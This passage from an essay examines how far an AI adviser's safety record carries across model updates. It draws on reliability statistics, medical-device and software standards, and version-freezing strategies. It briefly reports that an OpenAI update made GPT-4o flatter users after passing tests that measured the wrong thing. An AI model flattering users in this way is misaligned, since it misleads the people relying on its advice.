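Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had quantified no-worse confidence, although engineers and regulators rely on the idea all the time. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, a later paper by Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), gives examples of evidence that could support such confidence. The strongest is a change that only adds protection, such as an independent monitor that can shut down an otherwise unchanged system. Every dangerous failure of the new system would then also have been a failure of the old one, unless the monitor itself causes trouble. Fixing a known fault is weaker evidence, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. A better development process is weaker still, because a good process can produce a bad product.

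Salako and colleagues suggest basing confidence that a new version is no worse than the old one on how often similar changes have made things worse. If two of a company's last 20 updates increased the rate of dangerous answers about medicines, the company should be around 90% confident that the next one won't. Before testing, the next update's worst-case expected failure rate would then be about 1 in 10.

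Confidence that a new version of an AI system is no worse than the old one also has to be about a particular kind of question. In October 2025, OpenAI's scores for responses to users in distress had risen so far that someone could have been almost certain the new GPT-5 was no worse with those users, and still have doubted its answers to factual questions. The October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna scored lower than the previous version on all five of OpenAI's health tests, so confidence that it is no worse on health questions should be well below 50%.

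A change such as adding a short program that blocks overdoses could justify 99%. Retraining is closer to replacing the product. A retrained version can be worse on the questions one patient asks even if its average score went up, which is the usual argument for retraining.

### Ten updates in a row

An AI product's record usually has to survive many updates. If an assessor is 99% sure that each version is no worse than the one before, and judges each update independently, she can be only 0.99^10, or 90.4%, sure that all ten were harmless. With an original failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the worst-case expected failure rate of the latest version is

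1 − 0.9999 × 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

or about 1 in 10. At free ChatGPT's recent pace of one version every 44 days, ten updates take less than 15 months. After 200 updates, which would take about a generation, the figure reaches 87%. Nobody should believe that users would put up with such a chatbot. The sensible conclusion is that by then the original record contributes almost nothing, and any confidence in the current version has to come from tests along the way.

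The figure is lower if the doubts overlap. If the company checks all ten updates with the same test, and the assessor's only worry is that this test is useless, she has one doubt of 1% rather than ten. The lower figure is reassuring only if the test is sound, because otherwise none of the ten updates has been checked.

Small losses can add up even if no single update is disastrous. Kaplan's test of a small model could reliably detect a drop of about three percentage points. If each of ten updates lowered the score by two points, comparing each version only with the last could easily miss every drop, even though the final version would score 20 points lower than the original. Medical statisticians call this *biocreep* when it happens over a series of drugs, each tested only to show that it is not much worse than the one before.

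Comparing each new version with the original would reveal the loss, and would replace ten doubtful judgements with one. A developer can do this if it keeps the original running, or at least saves the original's answers to a fixed set of questions. Users of a chatbot generally can't, because the company has retired the original.

### A thousand winter drives

A harmless change can also make a record much less valuable. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates what a self-driving car's autumn and winter record is worth when the same car drives in the same city in spring and summer. In its calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios (each one traffic situation from start to finish) raised confidence in the car as much as about 120 failure-free summer ones.

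The assessor in the example wants to know whether the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. Before any driving, she is 80% sure that it fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000, and she believes the same about winter. She is also 90% sure that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter, because difficult conditions such as rain and poor visibility make up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones. If the car completes 200 summer scenarios without a failure, she can be at least 84.4% confident that it meets the 1 in 1,000 target. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this to 89.9%.

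More winter driving would add less and less, because it can't remove her doubt about whether summer is worse. The rate of 1,000 for 120 also depends on her starting numbers. The paper leaves out the proof, and a formula that Salako and colleagues published in 2021 gives about 160 under similar assumptions, so the figure is best treated as a rough guide.

More importantly, the car's software stayed the same when the season changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, so a hospital can't use their result to work out how many answers from last month's chatbot provide as much evidence as one from this month's.

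An extremely long record in one setting can even lower confidence that a system is safe in another. Salako and colleagues consider a company that has tested a car in one city and wants to use it in a new one. The company is 90% sure that the car meets its safety target in each city, and 95% sure that the new city is no worse than the first. It wants to show that the car has fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles in the new city. The figures in the table are for a car that hasn't yet driven there.

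| Miles without a death in the old city | Worst-case confidence in the new city |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 460 million | 94% |
| 10 billion | 86% |
| 100 billion | Below 0.1% |

A car that only just met the target of one death in 10 billion miles would almost certainly have killed someone within 100 billion. A car that has driven that far without a death must therefore be even safer than the target in the old city. But the company's stated beliefs allow for the strange possibility that a car this safe in the old city is slightly too dangerous in the new one. As the death-free record grows, this possibility explains the record better than the alternatives do.

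Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience gives no reason to believe this. The objection is sound, and the company could rule out that possibility by saying more about how the two cities are related. As with the correlated failures that Salako and Zhao studied, the collapse is mainly a sign that the assumptions leave something out.

### The objection to machine learning

All these calculations assume that an assessor can reasonably put a number on no-worse confidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the research laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, doubted this for machine learning. They wrote that data from earlier versions probably could not support a reliability claim about a new one, because nobody can explain how the models work. Engineers who change ten lines of an ordinary program can often show which functions the change affects,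 but retraining can change millions of weights, and nobody can tell which answers will stay the same.

Engineers have models that predict how software becomes more reliable as they fix its faults. Bloomfield and colleagues also argued against relying on such a trend for self-driving cars, because reliability can fall as well as rise from one version to the next. They said each new version would need some road testing of its own, and they worried that frequent updates could require an impossible amount of testing.

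Later the same year, Salako and colleagues criticised throwing away evidence after any change, as one industrial safety standard requires. They argued that a small change can greatly reduce reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, "but a little less so". Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also reject both keeping the whole record and discarding it, and they include retraining among the changes that make the record's value uncertain. Neither paper measures how much of a record survives retraining, so the doubt raised in 2021 remains unresolved.

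The doubt applies most to arguments that depend on understanding the change. It applies less to counting, because a developer could look back at 50 updates and count how many made each kind of failure more common. This would give a figure for no-worse confidence without anyone having to explain the model. It would work well for common mistakes whose effects appear quickly. Rare mistakes would require a lot of testing, since detecting that an update had doubled a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 answers from each version, by the formula used for the sprained ankles. If the harm takes ten years to appear, the developer could assess only updates made at least ten years ago.

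### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

For decades, American regulators have often let a manufacturer sell a new medical device without a clinical trial if it shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. That older device may have reached the market the same way.

The ASR XL was an artificial hip in which a metal ball turned in a metal cup. Its manufacturer, DePuy, did not have to test it in a clinical trial before selling it in the United States. In 2013, Brent Ardaugh and two colleagues traced its claims of equivalence to earlier devices back through 95 devices and more than five decades. Some of the oldest metal hips among them had fallen out of use because too many failed.

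DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had put them into about 93,000 people worldwide. By then, data from a British registry showed that about one in eight patients with the ASR XL had needed another operation within five years. Wear between the metal surfaces released particles that could damage the surrounding tissue.

The chain failed for two of the reasons that make AI updates hard to judge. Each device was compared mostly with a recent relative, so a series of acceptable differences could lead to a very different device. And artificial hips take years to fail, so a company could base a new one on an earlier one before anyone knew how the earlier one had turned out. Even starting from a perfect hip, 20 steps in a single line, each with 99% confidence that the new hip was no worse than the last, would give a worst-case expected failure rate above 18%.

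Substantial equivalence can still be a reasonable test for some devices. Many have reached patients this way without a disaster, and requiring a trial for every new screw or bandage would delay useful improvements. But the hip case shows that similarity to a chain of earlier devices is a poor substitute for a record of what happened to patients. National registries supplied that record, and Australia's had detected the high failure rate before the worldwide recall.

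### Ariane 5

Software can also fail when nobody has changed it. The guidance software of the European rocket Ariane 4 had worked on dozens of flights, and engineers reused it in the larger Ariane 5. On the new rocket's first flight, in June 1996, a number related to its sideways speed was too large for the space the software had for storing it, and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The rocket swerved and broke apart about 40 seconds into the flight.

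Ariane 5 built up sideways speed much faster than Ariane 4. On an Ariane 4 flight, the number could never get large enough to cause the failure, so even a thousand more successful flights would have given no evidence about what would happen if it did. Littlewood and colleagues use the case as an example. In their terms, people wrongly believed that the new environment was no worse than the old one.

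The engineers who wrote the original software had considered the danger. They left that number unprotected because they had correctly worked out that it would stay within limits on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5, the calculation that converted it wasn't needed after lift-off. Checking the old reasoning against the new flight path, or running the software with simulated data from that path, could have revealed the fault before launch.

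An AI model's track record may not carry over to a new use even if its weights stay the same. For example, a hospital might put a model into its triage system after the model has answered office workers' questions well for a year. Those answers are evidence of how it will handle emergencies only if some of the questions were about emergencies.

### Changing a recipe

A tradition usually changes in smaller pieces. A cook who soaks her manioc for three nights instead of four knows what she has changed, and the other steps stay the same. Her neighbours still soak theirs for four nights, so if her family falls ill, she can check whether theirs have too, and she can go back to the old method the next week. A new way of preparing food generally has to spread from one household to another. An AI company can change the answers that hundreds of millions of people get within days, possibly on every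 subject, and retire the old version so that users can no longer compare the two.

Small, visible changes make it easier to know which record belongs to which method, but they can still be dangerous. Women in Bandundu knew that they were soaking their roots for one night instead of several, and the shortcut still exposed their families to konzo. A village could also reach a single night of soaking gradually, by dropping one night in each generation. Every mother would teach her daughter almost the same recipe, so no step would look like a new practice.

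Changes to a tradition can also go unnoticed. The Belgian women could not have known that their slimming pills now contained *Aristolochia*. Its Chinese name was similar to that of the herb it replaced, and the prescription had not changed. Any record the original herb had did not apply to the new pills.

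## How stable must an advising system be for trust to accumulate?

Regulators in several fields let a product's past use count as evidence of its safety, so they have had to decide how much the product can change before that use no longer counts. The table compares five of their rules. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety equipment, and DO-178C is the standard for airliner software.

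| Product | Past use required | Changes allowed | Reporting of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional herbal medicine in the EU | 30 years, at least 15 of them in the EU | Different inactive ingredients, or fewer or smaller amounts of ingredients | A review of published safety data, then normal monitoring of side effects |
| Traditional food new to the EU | 25 years in the customary diet of many people in one country | New production methods that don't significantly alter the food | Sellers must pass on new safety information immediately |
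| Reused software under IEC 61508 | 300 to 300,000 failure-free demands, for 95% confidence | None, unless engineers can justify keeping the old data | Users need an effective system for noticing and recording faults |
| Reused software under DO-178C | No fixed length | The applicant must assess the effect of each change | Problem reports must be good enough to rely on |
| AI medical device in the United States | None | Those in a plan that the regulator has approved in advance | Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries |

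### Old remedies and foreign foods

Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a company can register a traditional herbal medicine without running clinical trials if it shows that people have used the medicine, or a "corresponding product", for 30 years. A corresponding product has the same active ingredients, an equivalent strength and dose, and a similar purpose. The company can therefore change a tablet's coating and still count the earlier years of use, but not if it doubles the dose. The rule covers only remedies that people can take without a doctor's supervision, and the company must state on the label that the claimed use is based only on long-standing use.

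European legislators added these provisions in 2004. According to the copy of their text held by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, they accepted that a long tradition reduces the need for trials but does not rule out safety concerns, so authorities can demand any safety data they need. They still required laboratory tests of quality, because a remedy's long history doesn't show what is in this year's tablets.

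The rule's main weakness is that it counts years of use, not what happened to the users. A company can meet the 30-year requirement with books or expert testimony. *The quest for modernisation of traditional Chinese medicine* describes long use as an indication of safety but not proof. Some species of *Aristolochia*, the plant in the Belgian slimming pills, were reported to be toxic to people as early as 1825, according to *Aristolochic Acid-Induced Genotoxicity and Toxicogenomic Changes in Rodents*. Yet people kept using the plants, and *Traditional Herbal Medicine in Mesoamerica* counts 95 recorded uses of 14 species in that region, often for digestive problems.

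*Aristolochia* would have passed the 30-year test many times over. Authorities must also refuse a product that could be harmful in normal use, but this rule protects patients only once somebody knows about the harm.

A new directive will repeal this one, according to *EU Pharma Package*. The EMA's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* gives 2026 as the expected start, with a transition period until 2028.

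The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2015/2283 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) has a similar rule for foods that are traditional elsewhere but new to Europe. To sell an ordinary novel food, a company must supply scientific evidence that it is safe. If the food has been eaten elsewhere for 25 years, the company can instead document that history and the food's composition. The member states and the EU's food safety authority then have four months to object. Objectors must give reasons to think the food could be dangerous, so a good history shifts much of the burden of proof onto them.

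A food's history of safe use applies to the way it was produced as well as to the food itself. If manioc flour were new to Europe, a company that soaked the roots for one night could not rely on the history of people who soaked them for four, because the shorter soaking leaves more cyanide in the flour. In *Guidance on the scientific requirements for a notification and application for authorisation*, Turck, Bohn and colleagues (2024) tell companies that have changed a traditional process to compare the composition of the new product with the old. Companies must also describe the precautions people traditionally take when preparing the food, and normally analyse at least five separately produced batches.

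These demands have kept most applicants out. By May 2020, a little over two years after the rule took effect, the EU had authorised four traditional foods, including the grain fonio and cocoa fruit pulp. These and a fifth awaiting authorisation made up less than 10% of the notifications companies had submitted, according to EU Food Law's *Regulating Traditional Foods from Third Countries Within EU has Produced Mixed Results* (2020). The food safety authority had objected to three others because the companies hadn't supplied measurements of possible toxins, which it wanted no matter how many people had eaten the food.

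### Software that has already run

Engineers call software *proven in use* if they accept its past operation as evidence that it is safe. An advisory annex to IEC 61508 sets out how much failure-free operation they need for each of four levels of safety, and Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce the figures in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. For 95% confidence, a system that acts only on demand needs 300 demands at the lowest level and 300,000 at the highest. Software that runs continuously needs 3 million to 3 billion hours, depending on the level. These figures all come from the rule of three.

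Daniels and Tudor point out that the conditions are restrictive. The result holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and for the same pattern of use. If anyone changes the software, the count starts again unless there is a good reason to keep the earlier data.

They also reject the calculation itself, because it assumes that software has the same chance of failing every time it runs. A program that keeps a count in 16 bits can't store a number above 65,535, so it might work perfectly 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. A program that can't handle 29 February could run for 35,040 hours, from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, and fail the next day.

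Records still have value despite these examples, since anyone who had watched the second program through one leap day would have found the fault. But the examples show that a record has to cover every condition that matters, and that running a million copies for an hour each can't replace running one copy through a whole cycle. Daniels and Tudor would rather prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, and Tudor's company sells a tool for doing this. Nobody has a complete specification of good medical advice, so a developer can't replace a chatbot's record with such a proof.

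Under DO-178C, a company can ask for credit for a program's *product service history*. The authorities consider how well the company kept track of versions, whether users reported problems, and how closely the old use resembles the new one. The standard gives no guidance on predicting failure rates, because its drafters had no confidence in the available methods. Daniels and Tudor say industry is lobbying for ready-made software to qualify on its service history even if it wasn't developed to a safety standard. They think this would give people too much confidence in the software.

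### Approving changes in advance

In December 2022, the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve a *predetermined change control plan* for a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. For example, a company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner, and to release the new version only if it misses no more strokes than the old one.

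Congress also barred manufacturers from claiming that a new device is equivalent to one that has changed under such a plan. They can compare the new device only with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved. This blocks one way of building the long chain of small differences that led to the ASR XL hip.

The plan requires testing instead of past use. That works for a device with one task and a store of scans on which doctors have agreed. A plan for a chatbot that answers questions on every subject would be much harder to write, since the company would have to list in advance what might change. Tests on stored cases also can't reveal a harm that takes years to appear.

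### What has to stay the same

An AI adviser can build up a track record only if people know which system the record belongs to. They need to identify the version, and the serving layer has to stay fixed or at least pass regular checks. Abbas and colleagues would assess the whole deployment, including the documents it searches and the information it stores about a user. A model with access to last month's conversations may advise the same person differently this month, even though its weights are the same. They also warn that a system close to the limit of its computing power may respond to heavy demand by cutting the model's input short or switching off a program that checks its answers. A record built up under light demand might therefore not apply at busy times.

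The use must also stay similar, as it had to for Ariane's guidance software. Somebody has to record outcomes, including those of people who never complain, and the company has to disclose every change so that investigators can match each outcome to the right version. European law defines which changes a herbal remedy can undergo and still keep its track record, but AI has no agreed equivalent. A new colour for the app is like a new tablet coating, but a new instruction to keep answers short could be more like a change in dose.

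The last condition is that a version must stay in service while it advises the people whose outcomes will form the record, until any harm has had time to appear, and then for as long as anyone wants to rely on the result. To show with 95% confidence that advice seriously harms fewer than 1 in 10,000 users, investigators need to follow 30,000 users and find no serious harm. If they can enroll 1,000 a day, enrollment takes 30 days. The table shows how long people could rely on the completed record before the version is withdrawn.

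| Harm | Latency | Record complete after | Time left if the version lasts 44 days | Time left if it lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drugs react badly | 1 day | 31 days | 13 days | 334 days |
| Paralysis, as in konzo | 6 weeks | 72 days | None | 293 days |
| Harm to a pregnancy | 9 months | 300 days | None | 65 days |
| Cancer in the patient's daughters | 15 years | 15 years | None | None |

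Versions of free ChatGPT have recently lasted 44 days on average, which is long enough to build trust only about harms that appear almost immediately. Keeping each version for a year would make a large difference to the middle two rows but none to the last.

Old outcomes still count for any advice that a new version also gives. These figures are based on the stricter assumption that each version starts with no record. An adviser can in fact change a great deal internally and keep much of its record, as long as its advice stays the same and somebody checks that it does.

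### Freezing a version

The simplest way to meet most of these conditions is to stop changing the system. If a hospital downloads an open model, one whose weights have been published, the developer can't alter the hospital's copy. The hospital can confirm that the file is unchanged by computing a checksum, a short code that would almost certainly change if even one weight did. If 50 hospitals run the same file with the same settings and each follows 20 patients a day, together they reach the 1,000 a day assumed above.

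A frozen system also keeps its errors and learns nothing new. Suppose it gives wrong advice in 0.1% of cases at first, and new research makes another 0.5% of its advice wrong each year. After two years its error rate would be about 1.1%. The hospital can let the system search current guidelines, but then part of the system is no longer frozen. The hospital can also fix some known errors from outside the system, for example with a short program that blocks a wrong dose. That leaves the rest of the record intact, but it only works for errors that someone can describe precisely.

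Whether to replace a frozen system depends on how bad the replacement might be. Suppose the frozen system errs on 0.1% of answers. Its successor probably errs on only 0.05%, but there is a 1% chance that something has gone wrong and it errs on 10%. Its expected error rate is

0.99 × 0.05% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.15%

The hospital would do better to keep the old system, even though the new one is 99% likely to be twice as good. Switching would be better if the chance of a bad successor were below about 0.5%.

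If errors can be recognised quickly, a short test is enough to decide between the frozen system and its successor. A version that errs on 10% of answers has a 48% chance of getting seven in a row right, so seven correct answers bring the successor's expected error rate just below the frozen system's 0.1%. After 30 correct answers, it falls to about 0.054%. Over the next ten million answers, the frozen system would make 10,000 errors and the successor about 5,400.

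Being able to switch back also helps. Suppose the hospital installs the successor without testing it, but would notice a bad version within a week and return to the old one. Its expected error rate over a year would be about 0.052%, because a bad version would do damage for only one week in 52. If the errors take 15 years to show, neither short tests nor switching back will help, and the expected error rate remains 0.15%. The case for freezing the system is therefore strongest when harms take a long time to appear, and weak when they appear quickly.

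### Running old and new versions together

A hospital can also update the system while keeping the old version running. The new version first answers the same questions as the old one, without patients seeing its answers. Doctors then compare the two sets of answers.

Suppose the hospital does this with 10,000 questions, and the versions give the same advice on 9,700. The doctors need to read only the other 300 pairs to compare the versions' error counts. They find 12 questions that the new version got right and the old one got wrong, and 6 where the reverse was true. In the remaining pairs, both answers were acceptable or both were wrong. The new version therefore made six fewer errors.

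The comparison is most useful for harms that take years to appear. A doctor can check now whether both versions recommend the same drug at the same dose, even though she can't know whether it will cause cancer in 2041. If the versions agree on 3,000 questions about long-term drugs, the rule of three puts their rate of disagreement on such questions below 1 in 1,000. Even if every disagreement harmed a patient, the new version's rate of harmful advice would be at most 0.1 percentage points above the old one's. When the versions disagree and nobody can yet tell which is right, the hospital can keep using the old version's advice.

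Two answers can name the same drug but give different warnings, so somebody has to decide what counts as the same advice. The 3,000 questions may also leave out the kind that the new version gets wrong. Some disagreements will be normal variation, so the hospital should also run the old version twice and compare its answers. But these are ordinary testing problems, and the hospital can reduce them with more questions and more careful reading.

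Running two systems costs more than running one. A hospital also needs the company's cooperation, because it can't keep a commercial version running after the company withdraws it.

### Trusting the company's releases

Most people who use a chatbot can't stop it from changing or compare versions. If they trust the latest version because earlier ones performed well, they are trusting the company to release good versions. Each release is only one trial of the company's release process, even if that version answers a billion questions.

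Suppose a company has made 20 releases without a serious regression, meaning a change that makes the system much worse in some important way. If *p* is the chance of a serious regression at each release, the calculation behind the rule of three sets (1 − *p*)^20 equal to 0.05, so

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So at 95% confidence, the record is still consistent with a serious regression in up to about 14% of releases, or one in seven. One known failure among the 20 raises the figure to about 22%. In the hospital's example, a 14% chance of a bad successor would give an expected error rate of 1.4%, which is 14 times that of the frozen system.

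To show that fewer than 1% of releases go seriously wrong, the company would need 299 good ones in a row. At one release every 44 days, that would take 36 years. ChatGPT first appeared in November 2022, so none of its releases is old enough yet to count as free of harms that take ten years to appear.

A release process can earn trust if it stays the same for long enough. Daniels and Tudor argue that the process for airliner software has done so. The DO-178B standard came out in 1992, and its 2011 revision, DO-178C, made minimal changes to its core. When they wrote, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service. They knew of no accident in passenger service that had destroyed an aircraft because software developed to either version failed to meet its specification.

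A record of meeting specifications is limited evidence of safety, because the specifications can be wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after software on each plane responded to a single faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The software had followed its specification, but the specification was dangerous. An AI company's releases could likewise pass tests that measure the wrong thing, as did OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

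Aviation's process has been stable for decades, while AI companies keep revising theirs. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems of that kind as reasons to stop a launch. This was sensible, but it makes earlier releases weaker evidence about later ones. A company that fixes its process after every failure may improve quickly but never build a long record with any one process.

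### Human advisers change too

Someone could object that these conditions would rule out trusting a doctor. She learns new treatments, forgets old ones, has bad days and grows older, and nobody expects her to stay the same for fifteen years.

This is true, and patients do rely on her, but mostly because of evidence other than her personal record, which few of them ever see. She has passed examinations, other doctors can recognise her mistakes, and the drugs she prescribes have usually been through trials. When she recommends a drug for thirty years, the patient relies more on the drug's history than on hers.

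A doctor can also lose the benefit of her record when what she does changes suddenly. Around 1990, surgeons began to remove gallbladders by keyhole surgery instead of through a large cut. In 1995, Moore and Bennett estimated that a surgeon's risk of injuring the bile duct was 1.7% in the first keyhole operation and 0.17% by the fiftieth. Patients still faced the risks of a surgeon learning the new operation, even if she had a long record in the old one.

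Most groups of human advisers change more gradually. A clinic with 20 doctors that replaces two a year will have a different staff within a decade or so, but in any one year most patients see the same doctors, and the experienced doctors can notice if a newcomer gives strange advice. When a company updates its chatbot, it replaces the adviser of hundreds of millions of people within days. The change would be more like the clinic's if the company moved a tenth of its users to the new version each month and compared their results with those of the rest.

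### What companies promise

AI companies make promises about stability mostly to programmers and business customers. OpenAI offers them pinned versions, which it recommends to anyone who needs consistent behaviour. In their 2025 documentation, Google promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind a name ending in "latest", and Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Anthropic also generally listed retirement dates no earlier than a year after release. Companies often revise such terms, so a hospital would want them in its contract.

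Sixty days is enough to run the old and new versions side by side and look for harms that appear quickly. It is too short for the konzo example, which needed 72 days. A year would cover a pregnancy but would miss harms that take longer than a year to appear.

In November 2023, OpenAI began attaching a code to its API answers. The code changes when the company changes the configuration behind the model. A programmer who saves the codes can tell that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it affected the advice.

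Ordinary ChatGPT users have had little notice before losing a model. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users after they protested. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and did so two weeks later.

In November 2025, Anthropic also committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, though it did not promise to keep those models available to users. The commitment could still help people investigate harms that take years to appear. If doctors find an unexplained cluster of kidney disease in 2040, investigators could ask the model that advised the patients the same questions again and see what it recommends. They would need Anthropic to give them access, and somebody would need to have kept the instructions and settings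 as well as the weights.
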